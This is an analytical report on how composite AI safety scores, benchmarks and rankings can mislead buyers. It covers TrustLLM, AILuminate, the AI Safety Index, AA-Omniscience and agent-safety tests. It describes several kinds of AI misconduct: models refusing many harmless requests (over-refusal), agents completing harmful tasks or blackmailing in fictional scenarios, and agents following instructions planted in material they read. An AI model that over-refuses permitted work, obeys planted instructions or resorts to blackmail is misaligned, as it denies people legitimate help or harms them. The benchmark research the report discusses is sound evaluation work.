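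An average can hide a missing result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades for AI companies, includes results from HELM Safety, a group of five tests from Stanford University. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 both average 0.87. Grok's average includes its 0.63 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its average matches the mean of its other four scores. With the zero included, it would be 0.70. The zero is probably a technical fault, since even guessing should earn some points on a multiple-choice test. Leaving it out may have been sensible, but it means the two averages measure different things. Without BBQ, Grok would have averaged about 0.94.

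The results that the Future of Life Institute took from the Center for AI Safety have a similar gap for Alibaba's Qwen model. Qwen's average covers five benchmarks, compared with six for the other models. The missing benchmark tests how well agents resist malicious instructions, so Qwen's average leaves out the result most directly related to unsafe action.

### Seven models and six measures

The table shows how much these choices matter. It uses TrustLLM results for seven models, all now superseded, that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025. Higher scores are better.

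| Model | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Ethics | Robustness | Published total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
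| o3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GLM 4 (32B) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, have the same overall safety score, 0.64. GLM 4 scores much higher on fairness (0.61 to 0.43) but lower on privacy (0.52 to 0.60). A bank screening loan applicants and a clinic handling medical records might reasonably want different models, but neither could choose between these two using the overall score.

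The published totals are all between 0.002 and 0.013 higher than plain averages of the six subscores. Ordinary rounding cannot explain this, because even if it had lowered each of o3's subscores as far as possible, their true average would be below 0.602, which rounds to 0.60, not the published 0.61. Most likely, someone cut off the subscores' extra decimals instead of rounding them. The true averages could then be up to 0.01 higher, which would fit all seven totals. The weights may instead be slightly unequal, since moving two percentage points of weight from truthfulness to ethics also reproduces every total. The 2026 edition of the table supports the first explanation, because its totals match plain averages to within ordinary rounding.

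In an unweighted average of the published subscores, GLM 4 leads Claude by 0.637 to 0.632, a gap smaller than some of those unexplained differences. If truthfulness gets half the weight and the other five measures get a tenth each, DeepSeek R1 comes first with 0.619. If privacy gets half the weight instead, Claude comes first, also with 0.619, and GLM 4 falls to fourth.

A supplier who could choose the weights after seeing the results would have even more freedom. Grok 3 ranks fifth on the plain average, but it narrowly beats all six rivals when robustness gets 52% of the weight, truthfulness 40% and ethics 8%. But no set of weights would put Gemini, Llama or o3 alone in first place.

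Changing the scale can also change the winner, even with equal weights. The seven fairness scores are spread over 0.23 points and the safety scores over only 0.05, so fairness has far more influence on the ranking. An analyst could correct for this by rescaling each measure so that the worst of the seven models gets 0 and the best gets 1. Claude then leads easily, with an average of 0.80 to GLM 4's 0.56. But this method also stretches the small safety gap, from 0.60 to 0.65, into the full range from 0 to 1.

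### When a good result cancels a bad one

All these weighted averages use compensatory scoring, in which a good result on one measure offsets a bad result on another by an amount that depends on the weights. GLM 4's advantage on fairness more than offsets its weaknesses on privacy and ethics, and the score doesn't account for whether the people whose data it might leak would accept that tradeoff.

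Other rules limit how much a high score can offset a low one. The geometric mean multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. Very low scores reduce it more than they reduce the arithmetic mean, since halving one score requires doubling another to make up for it, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. High scores can still partly offset low ones that are above zero. A stricter rule uses only each model's lowest score, so its other scores cannot compensate.

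| Model | Plain average | Half the weight on truthfulness | Half the weight on privacy | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.632 | 0.595 | **0.619** | 0.616 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.618 | **0.619** | 0.603 | 0.601 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.612 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.593 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.42 |
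| Grok 3 Beta | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.588 | 0.38 |
| GLM 4 (32B) | **0.637** | 0.610 | 0.590 | **0.630** | **0.52** |

The lowest-score rule produces an odd ranking here, even though it sounds cautious. Llama 4 comes second, although it is last on the plain average. GLM 4 has its lowest score on privacy and the other six models have theirs on fairness, so the rule compares GLM 4's privacy score with the others' fairness scores. That comparison means very little if the fairness tests are harder than the privacy tests.

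A floor, which is a minimum result required on one measure regardless of the others, is more selective. Suppose a buyer requires at least 0.55 on privacy. GLM 4 and Llama 4 drop out, and Claude has the best plain average of the rest. If the buyer also requires 0.55 on truthfulness, Claude falls short by 0.01 and DeepSeek R1 has the best average. High results on other measures can't make up for a result below the floor, but averaging still lets the remaining models offset low results with high ones.

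Floors suit failures that a buyer could not tolerate at any price. But with a floor of 0.55, a model that scores 0.54 fails and one that scores 0.55 passes, even if repeating the test might have reversed the results. A floor should therefore be based on the consequences of failure in a particular use. The 0.55 floor is not based on them, and a score of 0.55 on TrustLLM's privacy tests doesn't correspond to any known number of leaked records.

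### Letting buyers set their own priorities

Another approach is to let each buyer choose the weights. Few people can say whether privacy should count for 23% or 31%, so Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, proposed asking buyers to state only roughly which measures matter more and how confident they are in that judgement. A computer then draws many sets of weights at random, favouring sets that fit the description, and works out which model has the highest weighted average for each. A model's score is the share of draws in which it ranks first.

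Steinle, who works at the American research organisation MITRE, tried the method on older TrustLLM results for 21 models. With no stated preference, GPT-4 won about 45% of the draws and a version of Llama 2 came second. A modest preference for privacy put Llama 2 first with 44%, and a strong one raised its share to 99%. Emphasising robustness favoured GPT-4. The method exposes such tradeoffs well, and a buyer can rerun it with different priorities in seconds.

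It also narrows the choice better than a common alternative, which discards a model only if another model beats it on every measure. That rule kept 11 of the 21 models, but only five of those ranked first under any of the 100 million sets of weights drawn.

Preference sampling still lets high scores offset low ones, because every draw uses a weighted average. When Steinle emphasised fairness, Open Assistant won despite having the lowest scores of all 21 models for truthfulness and machine ethics. Counting only wins also discards useful information. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the second-highest overall score under simple averaging but received zero because it never won a draw. A cautious buyer might well prefer a model that comes second under almost any priorities to one that wins under some and does terribly under others. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise frequent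 runners-up.

### AILuminate's five grades

Many buyers prefer a letter or word grade to a decimal score. The industry association MLCommons provides one through AILuminate, a benchmark intended partly for purchasers. The official test uses 12,000 unpublished prompts in each language. AI models check the responses against the benchmark's rules, and the grade depends on how often the tested system breaks them.

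MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets every grade except "Excellent" relative to a reference, which is a blend of the two best-performing small models with openly available weights. A system is rated "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference. Below that range it is "Very Good", above it and up to three times the reference it is "Fair", and beyond three times it is "Poor". An "Excellent" system must give fewer than 0.1% violating responses, regardless of the reference.

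Suppose the reference gives 120 bad responses out of 12,000. A system with 50 is then "Very Good" overall. If the prompts and the reference's failures are both spread evenly over AILuminate's twelve hazard categories, the reference has ten bad responses in each. All 50 of the other system's failures could concern weapons, which would make it five times worse than the reference in that category and earn it a "Poor" there. A buyer could see this in the grades MLCommons publishes for each hazard, but not in the overall grade.

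Five of AILuminate's twelve hazards are physical: child sexual exploitation, weapons capable of mass harm, sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and violent crime. Five are non-physical: defamation, hate, intellectual property, non-violent crime and privacy. The last two are sexual content and specialised advice. The list covers offensive content well, but factual error appears mainly as defamation and as unqualified medical, legal, financial or electoral advice, which AILuminate defines as advice without a disclaimer. A response that gives a correct dosage without a disclaimer is therefore a violation, and one that gives a wrong dosage may pass if it includes a disclaimer.

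The privacy category covers sensitive personal information in a response, but not whether one customer can open another's session. The benchmark does not test unsafe actions, because each test consists of one message and one text reply. MLCommons also leaves out bias, because it may take a longer exchange to appear. The benchmark covers mass-harm weapons but not loss of control, and it assumes a user who intends harm to others or to themselves.

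MLCommons warns that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses but cannot establish that a model is safe. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells readers not to rely solely on the benchmark when checking suppliers' claims. One set of results also omits models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its criteria, because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out.

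The current safety benchmark is version 1.0, with public results in English and French. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) calls the release that added French version 1.1, but MLCommons now lists both languages under 1.0. A separate benchmark for jailbreaks is still a draft, version 0.5, and MLCommons has removed the models' names from its results, so a buyer cannot look up a product. MLCommons also has web pages for agentic and multimodal benchmarks, which suggests that it plans to test more than single text replies.

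### Company grades and existential safety

The AI Safety Index grades companies, not products. Its latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

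| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Every company with a passing overall grade has a lower grade for existential safety than it has overall. Because the overall grade is an average, a change in this one domain has little effect on it. Anthropic's D+ in the domain is worth less than 1.7 points, so if that score fell to zero, the company's overall score would drop by less than 0.3. It would still be at least 2.37, enough to keep a C+. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and one reviewer described Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk as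 "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Existential safety counts for a sixth of the total because the institute chose six domains. If it had split information sharing into two domains, that share would have fallen to a seventh without anyone deciding that extinction mattered less. Readers who think existential risks outweigh everything else would want a much larger share or a required minimum score, while those who think the risks are speculative might want to leave them out.

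The overall grade is also a poor measure of ordinary failures. TrustLLM is one of nine indicators in the domain for current harms. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, TrustLLM's truthfulness score would account for about 0.3% of a company's overall grade. Tests of lying and overconfidence elsewhere in the domain would add a little to that share. The true share is unknown, because reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly describes the index as more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products.

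### The case for composites

A composite score is as easy to read and compare as any other short label, and a shared test prevents each supplier from choosing the benchmarks on which it scores well. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 of them had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Without common tests, buyers often cannot compare two suppliers on any type of failure.

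MLCommons (2026) makes a similar argument for its planned "risk label", a summary of AILuminate results for procurement staff and other non-specialists. Existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but do not specify which measurements would show that a model's risk is acceptable. A consistent label could help fill that gap and would be better evidence than a supplier's assurance that its product is safe.

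The loss of detail does little harm if the component scores are published alongside the total, because readers can then apply their own weights, as with the TrustLLM table, and find mistakes. In the 2026 index, for example, Gemini averages 0.77 on AIR-Bench, a large test of whether models refuse harmful requests, but its scores in the four broad areas that make up the test range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average cannot be lower than all of its components, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set of results, and a buyer who saw only the average could not have noticed the discrepancy.

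Composites are also harmless when their components are strongly correlated, because the weights then barely affect the ranking. This is partly true of the weakest models. In the 2026 TrustLLM results, Mistral Large 3 scored below Claude Opus 4.7 on all six measures, so no weighted average could put it ahead. It was also last on average in the three other groups of safety benchmarks that the institute used. A composite is fairly reliable for ruling out such a model, but it could not have settled the choice between Claude 4 Opus and GLM 4, which depended on how much a buyer cared about privacy and fairness.

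## When reducing one failure increases another

A single safety label loses little information if different failures rise and fall together. A buyer who chose the model with the fewest leaks would then usually also get one of the most accurate and least offensive models. If the failures are unrelated, a good result on one doesn't help the buyer predict the others. If they are opposed, a good result on one makes a bad result on another more likely.

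Researchers usually check this by ranking the same models on two tests and calculating the rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.9 means that a model that beats another on the first test will also beat it on the second about 86% of the time. At 0.22 the figure is about 57%, compared with 50% by chance.

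### How far safety scores agree

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between tests of agent safety. They ran three of the tests on the same 18 models, all released in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. InjecAgent plants instructions in material that an agent reads, like the white text in the supplier's document. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent will complete. The table shows scores for four of the models, and higher scores are safer.

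| Model | Recognises harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Does not complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records and the second worst at resisting planted instructions. Its good score may partly reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of the task gets done. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails therefore looks almost as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues do not think the conflicting results make any of these tests invalid, because each measures a different behaviour. But a supplier could honestly call a model "safe for agents"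 based on one test even if it would rank near the bottom on another.

The broadest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and discarded eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings. It sorted the safety benchmarks under seven headings: refusal, over-refusal, detection of unsafe content, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Even benchmarks under the same heading often ranked the models differently. For refusal, bias and detection, many of the correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not blame the benchmarks, since bias, for example, may have several independent parts.

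*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for hallucination, bias and harmful content, using a benchmark of the same name run by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. In results from the benchmark's second version, Giskard (2025) compared models' safety with their ratings on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Higher-rated models were better at resisting misinformation and jailbreaks written in code, but they were no less biased.

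Those results limit how closely bias and misinformation can be related, because two failures can't be perfectly correlated if only one of them correlates with capability. For example, if resistance to misinformation had a correlation of 0.8 with the LM Arena ratings and bias had none, the correlation between the two could not exceed 0.6.

Some evidence suggests instead that different aspects of safety tend to go together. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed models' responses to MultiJail, a collection of harmful prompts in several languages. One underlying tendency to refuse explained most of the pattern across very different harms and was about seven times as strong as the next factor. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) found that models that did well on one aspect of SafeDialBench, a test of safety in conversation, generally did well on the others.

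Both results come from within a single benchmark, which probably explains much of the difference. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored 13 open models' answers to each set of prompts under all five marking schemes. Scores for the same harm on different benchmarks agreed more closely than scores for different harms on the same benchmark in only four of the ten harm categories examined. The four included fraud and adult content but not privacy, political campaigning or hate. A model's score for hate on one benchmark may therefore be a better guide to its scores for other harms on that benchmark than to its score for hate on another.

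Safety ratings depended heavily on the marking scheme. One benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, rated about 97% of responses to its own prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's stricter rule, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The most and least safe models ranked roughly the same under every scheme, but the ranks of models adapted for a particular industry, whose likely customers include banks and hospitals, varied more. One finance model's rank varied by nine places out of 13, and a medical model's by six.

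So a single label for "refuses harmful requests" may be reasonable, as long as everyone uses the same test. The evidence is much weaker for a label that also covers privacy, bias and the actions of AI agents.

### Refusing too much and too little

To show a tradeoff between two failures, researchers need to identify a mechanism that links them or run an experiment in which reducing one in a model increases the other. A correlation across models does not show what happens when a developer changes one of them, because models with less of one failure might have more of the other only because the companies that built them have different habits.

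The best-supported tradeoff is between harmful answers and over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A nurse who asks what dose of paracetamol is lethal may be treating an overdose, but someone planning a poisoning could ask almost the same question. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The relationship was strong, and no other pair of headings differed so clearly in how models answered individual questions.

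According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse a toxic prompt also changes its response to other prompts that it processes in a similar way. The paper measured the probability of refusal during the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, for a toxic prompt, a harmless prompt that looked toxic and an ordinary one. Over-refusal appeared early in training. The similarity between toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes stayed high throughout, so training that raised refusals of one also tended to raise refusals of the other.

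When harmful requests are rare, a stricter refusal policy can block many legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful. It refuses eight of the ten and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. A stricter version refuses nine of the ten but also 5% of the harmless ones, or about 500. The stricter version therefore blocks one more harmful request and about 400 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile if the additional harmful request was for a nerve agent, but hardly if it was for a rude poem. If a single safety label covers both kinds of request, the hospital can't tell from the label which kind the stricter version blocked.

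Some scoring rules even reward indiscriminate caution. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that called every record unsafe would catch them all and be right 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated that it would score 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results. o3-mini, the model best at recognising harmless records, scored only 0.70.

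Buyers should therefore ask for results on harmful and harmless requests from the same version of a model. They also need to know which test produced each result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Training a model to be truthful can also affect what it refuses. A model withholds an answer both when it responds "I don't know" to a question about a date and when it declines to explain how to make a bomb. If the same internal features contribute to both behaviors, training that changes one may disrupt the other.

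An early warning came from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju. It compared open models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers like those people prefer. The models had up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After training, they did better on questions of ethics but became less truthful, showed more stereotypical bias and leaked more private information. Toxicity changed little overall.

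People choosing between two chat replies can easily tell which is politer, but they seldom check every fact, and they cannot see whether an email address came from private correspondence. Preference training rewards the qualities these raters notice. The experiments show that truthfulness and privacy won't necessarily improve along with politeness, not that preference training must make models less truthful.

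*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) looked for the conflict inside the models. It linked hallucination to the loss of information related to refusal, and warned that overly aggressive safety training can suppress a model's knowledge. The proposed remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, so that researchers can identify the features involved in refusal and protect them during further training. According to the paper, this preserved the model's safety without increasing hallucinations.

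If this conflict occurs in larger models, customers that require truthfulness, as United States federal agencies do in their contracts for language models, should retest refusals whenever the supplier adjusts the model to meet that requirement. A supplier's quick fix after a scandal over harmful content could also make the model's factual answers worse.

### What models do when they do not know

Developers also have to choose whether a model should guess or admit ignorance when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests have encouraged guessing. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one isn't penalized, a model gains by attempting every question.

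Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is designed to penalise this. It tests factual knowledge in subjects such as health, law and business, and reports a "hallucination rate", which has a narrower meaning than its name suggests:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of its answers were wrong. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer.

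Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%. The published rates and scores are enough to estimate what each model did with 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
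| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Opus gave more correct answers than either Gemini model, but also over three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A researcher who will check every claim might prefer Opus. A council that puts answers straight onto its website would probably prefer Argon, although it had the lowest net score of the three and failed to give a full answer half the time.

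A buyer would not reach this conclusion from the overall rankings. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in the firm's general ranking, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Carbon (60 points) and Opus (59). Yet Astra's hallucination rate was 59%. AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in the general index, so Astra's guessing had already lowered its overall score, but its strength elsewhere more than made up for this.

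Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%, so guessing increased by nine percentage points in the update, while the model gained five points in the general index. A buyer needs both the rate and the accuracy to tell whether the new version made more mistakes. If the share of correct answers had risen from 60% to 70%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 20 to about 18 in every 100.

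The hallucination rate also does not show how often a model errs in ordinary work, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. An office assistant that checks its answers against the firm's own documents may behave quite differently. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. R-Judge has the same weakness in reverse.

"Hallucination rate" also has no standard definition. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis later put the same model at 50%. Figures this far apart almost certainly measure different things, and if a vendor's contract promised "a hallucination rate below 5%" without naming the test, it would be unclear which measure applied.

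### Privacy, fairness and robustness

Similar conflicts arise in older AI systems that sort and score people, for example by predicting who will repay a loan. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) reviewed work on fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and reliable estimates of uncertainty in such systems. He went through all ten pairs of these aims and found examples, in both directions, of work on one aim harming the other. Because he deliberately looked for harmful interactions, the review shows that conflicts are possible across the whole field but not how often they occur.

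The conflict between privacy and fairness has a particularly clear mechanism. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would be almost the same without any one person's record. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, a training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S. When ε and δ are close to zero, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so an attacker who studies the model learns very little about whether a particular person was in the data.

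In private training, developers limit how much any single record can change the model and then add random noise. The limit, called clipping, affects people from rare groups most. A model makes larger errors on groups it has seldom seen, so their records would normally cause larger corrections. Suppose 95 records from a common group would each change the model by 0.8 units, and five from a rare group would each change it by 4. The rare group supplies 20 of the 96 units, or 21%. If the developer caps each change at 1 unit, the rare group supplies only 5 of 81 units, or 6%, so the model learns less about the group for which it was already least accurate. Cresswell reports that this uneven clipping is the main reason private training widens gaps in accuracy between groups.

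Efforts to make AI systems fairer can harm privacy. To check whether a lender treats ethnic groups equally, someone usually has to collect data on ethnicity, which is sensitive and could leak. Training methods that improve accuracy for a small group also tend to make the model memorise more about that group's members. Removing a vulnerable group's records doesn't solve this, because another group then becomes the most exposed.

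To make a model more robust against attackers, developers can train it on deliberately altered inputs. Cresswell cites studies in which this training reduced accuracy on normal inputs and widened differences in accuracy between categories. Fairness measures can also make the groups they are meant to help more vulnerable to attack.

Not every privacy measure makes a model less accurate for minorities. Differential privacy does, and it protects people whose records were used in training. It would not stop an employee from pasting customer records into a chatbot, and a company can keep one customer from opening another's session without it. A buyer who asks only for "better privacy" might pay for differential privacy, lose accuracy for minorities, and still have these leaks.

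### Safety credit for ordinary progress

Some safety scores rise as a model becomes more capable. In a 2024 paper on safetywashing, which means presenting general improvement as progress on safety, Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score.

This need not matter to a buyer who only wants fewer errors, if a more capable model makes fewer of them, whatever the supplier calls the improvement. But the safety score then adds almost no information to the general ranking, and it is not evidence that the supplier has worked on failures that capability does not fix.

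Later work supports the charge against particular benchmarks. BBQ, the bias test on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero, includes questions in which the model is told that a man and a woman often go to the gym and must decide who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. When companies release a new commercial model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they publish.

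Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in tests of ethics. But results on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, had much more in common with other over-refusal tests than with any type of capability test. Privacy and unsafe behaviour were strongly related to capability, but more capable models did worse. One reason is that the unsafe behaviour group includes WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a model that knows more will look more dangerous.

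Wang and colleagues also found that, across 21 models, those with higher scores on general knowledge and science were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. A buyer who used capability as a rough guide to safety would misjudge the risk of blackmail and leaks.

The choice of measure can change the result even within one benchmark. On R-Judge, the average of a model's accuracies on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with its score on a general knowledge exam, whereas its accuracy on safe records alone correlated at 0.16. For the first nine models tested, the correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which looked at small models, likewise concluded that the overlap between capability and safety depends heavily on how each set of tests is built.

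*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gave ten leading models general knowledge questions and attacks in ten languages. Better knowledge went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. A model was therefore no safer in the languages it knew unusually well. This need not contradict Ren and colleagues, because removing each model's average also removes the difference between strong and weak models, which is the comparison that matters for safetywashing.

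Weak models can also appear safer than they are. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks, and some small models did better than large ones. These small models probably could not follow an elaborate role-play or decode a disguised request, so they rejected it without detecting the danger. If the supplier later improved such a model's comprehension, this resistance could disappear.

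### Tradeoffs that shrink

Some apparent tradeoffs come from testing too few models. In the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those less willing to complete harmful tasks were also worse at recognising harmless records (correlation −0.64), which looked like the familiar conflict between caution and over-refusal. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result is not very stable either, since leaving out one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

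Other tradeoffs are real but depend on the method. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses contrastive refinement, which trains a model to distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. In the hospital example, a model that could tell the nurse from the poisoner could refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Cresswell looks for conflicts, but also cites work by Sun and colleagues in which carefully chosen measures supported both fairness and robustness.

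Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% on the version in use in October 2026. The questions had changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's overall gains partly to lower hallucination.

The step from Argon to Carbon was more mixed. For every 100 questions, Carbon gave ten more correct answers but also about three more wrong ones, and its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. Many customers would accept that trade-off, but one that publishes answers unchecked might not. That customer would need separate figures for right and wrong answers to see the trade-off.

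## How safety scores and certificates enter a purchase

Whether a customer gets separate figures for separate failures depends largely on how it buys. In a formal purchase, an organisation studies the market, writes its requirements, invites bids, scores them, signs a contract and monitors the system. At every stage it can ask about a particular failure or accept a safety label instead. The table gives examples for a council that wants an agent to answer residents' questions and issue refunds.

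| Stage | Question about one failure | Label that can take its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market research | How often does each product invent an answer? | Position in a safety ranking |
| Requirements | Which refunds must a person approve? | "Safe and trustworthy AI" |
| Bids | How did you test whether one resident can see another's records? | A certificate for AI management |
| Scoring | How many wrong refunds did the agent issue in our trial? | Points for "safety" |
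| Contract | Who pays if the agent deletes records? | A promise to follow "responsible AI" principles |
| Monitoring | How many false answers did residents report this month? | Renewal of the certificate |

Many purchases skip several of these stages. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and concluded that cities acquired most AI without a formal competition. Employees could often buy a cheap tool with a government payment card, accept a free one or adopt a contract that another government had negotiated. The city then usually accepted the supplier's terms unchanged, and a public ranking may have been the only safety information employees could easily find.

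### Market research: Microsoft's safety ranking

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a safety ranking for the AI models it offers through Azure, its cloud service. Customers could already compare the models by quality, cost and speed. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said the ranking would let them "just directly shop and understand" the models, Verdict reported.

Verdict reported that the ranking was based on ToxiGen, which measures how well a model recognises implied hate speech about 13 minority groups, and WMDP, the exam on weapons-related knowledge. But according to Microsoft's announcement, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025), the main ranking used only a third test, HarmBench, and ToxiGen and WMDP had separate lists. Microsoft's April 2026 description of its method describes the same arrangement.

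HarmBench consists of requests for harmful output, such as help with cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment or disinformation. Microsoft sorts them into three groups (standard harms, harms that depend on context, and copyright violations), calculates an attack success rate for each, and combines the three rates using weights it doesn't publish. If the groups count equally, reproducing copyrighted text affects the combined score as much as the whole group that includes cybercrime.

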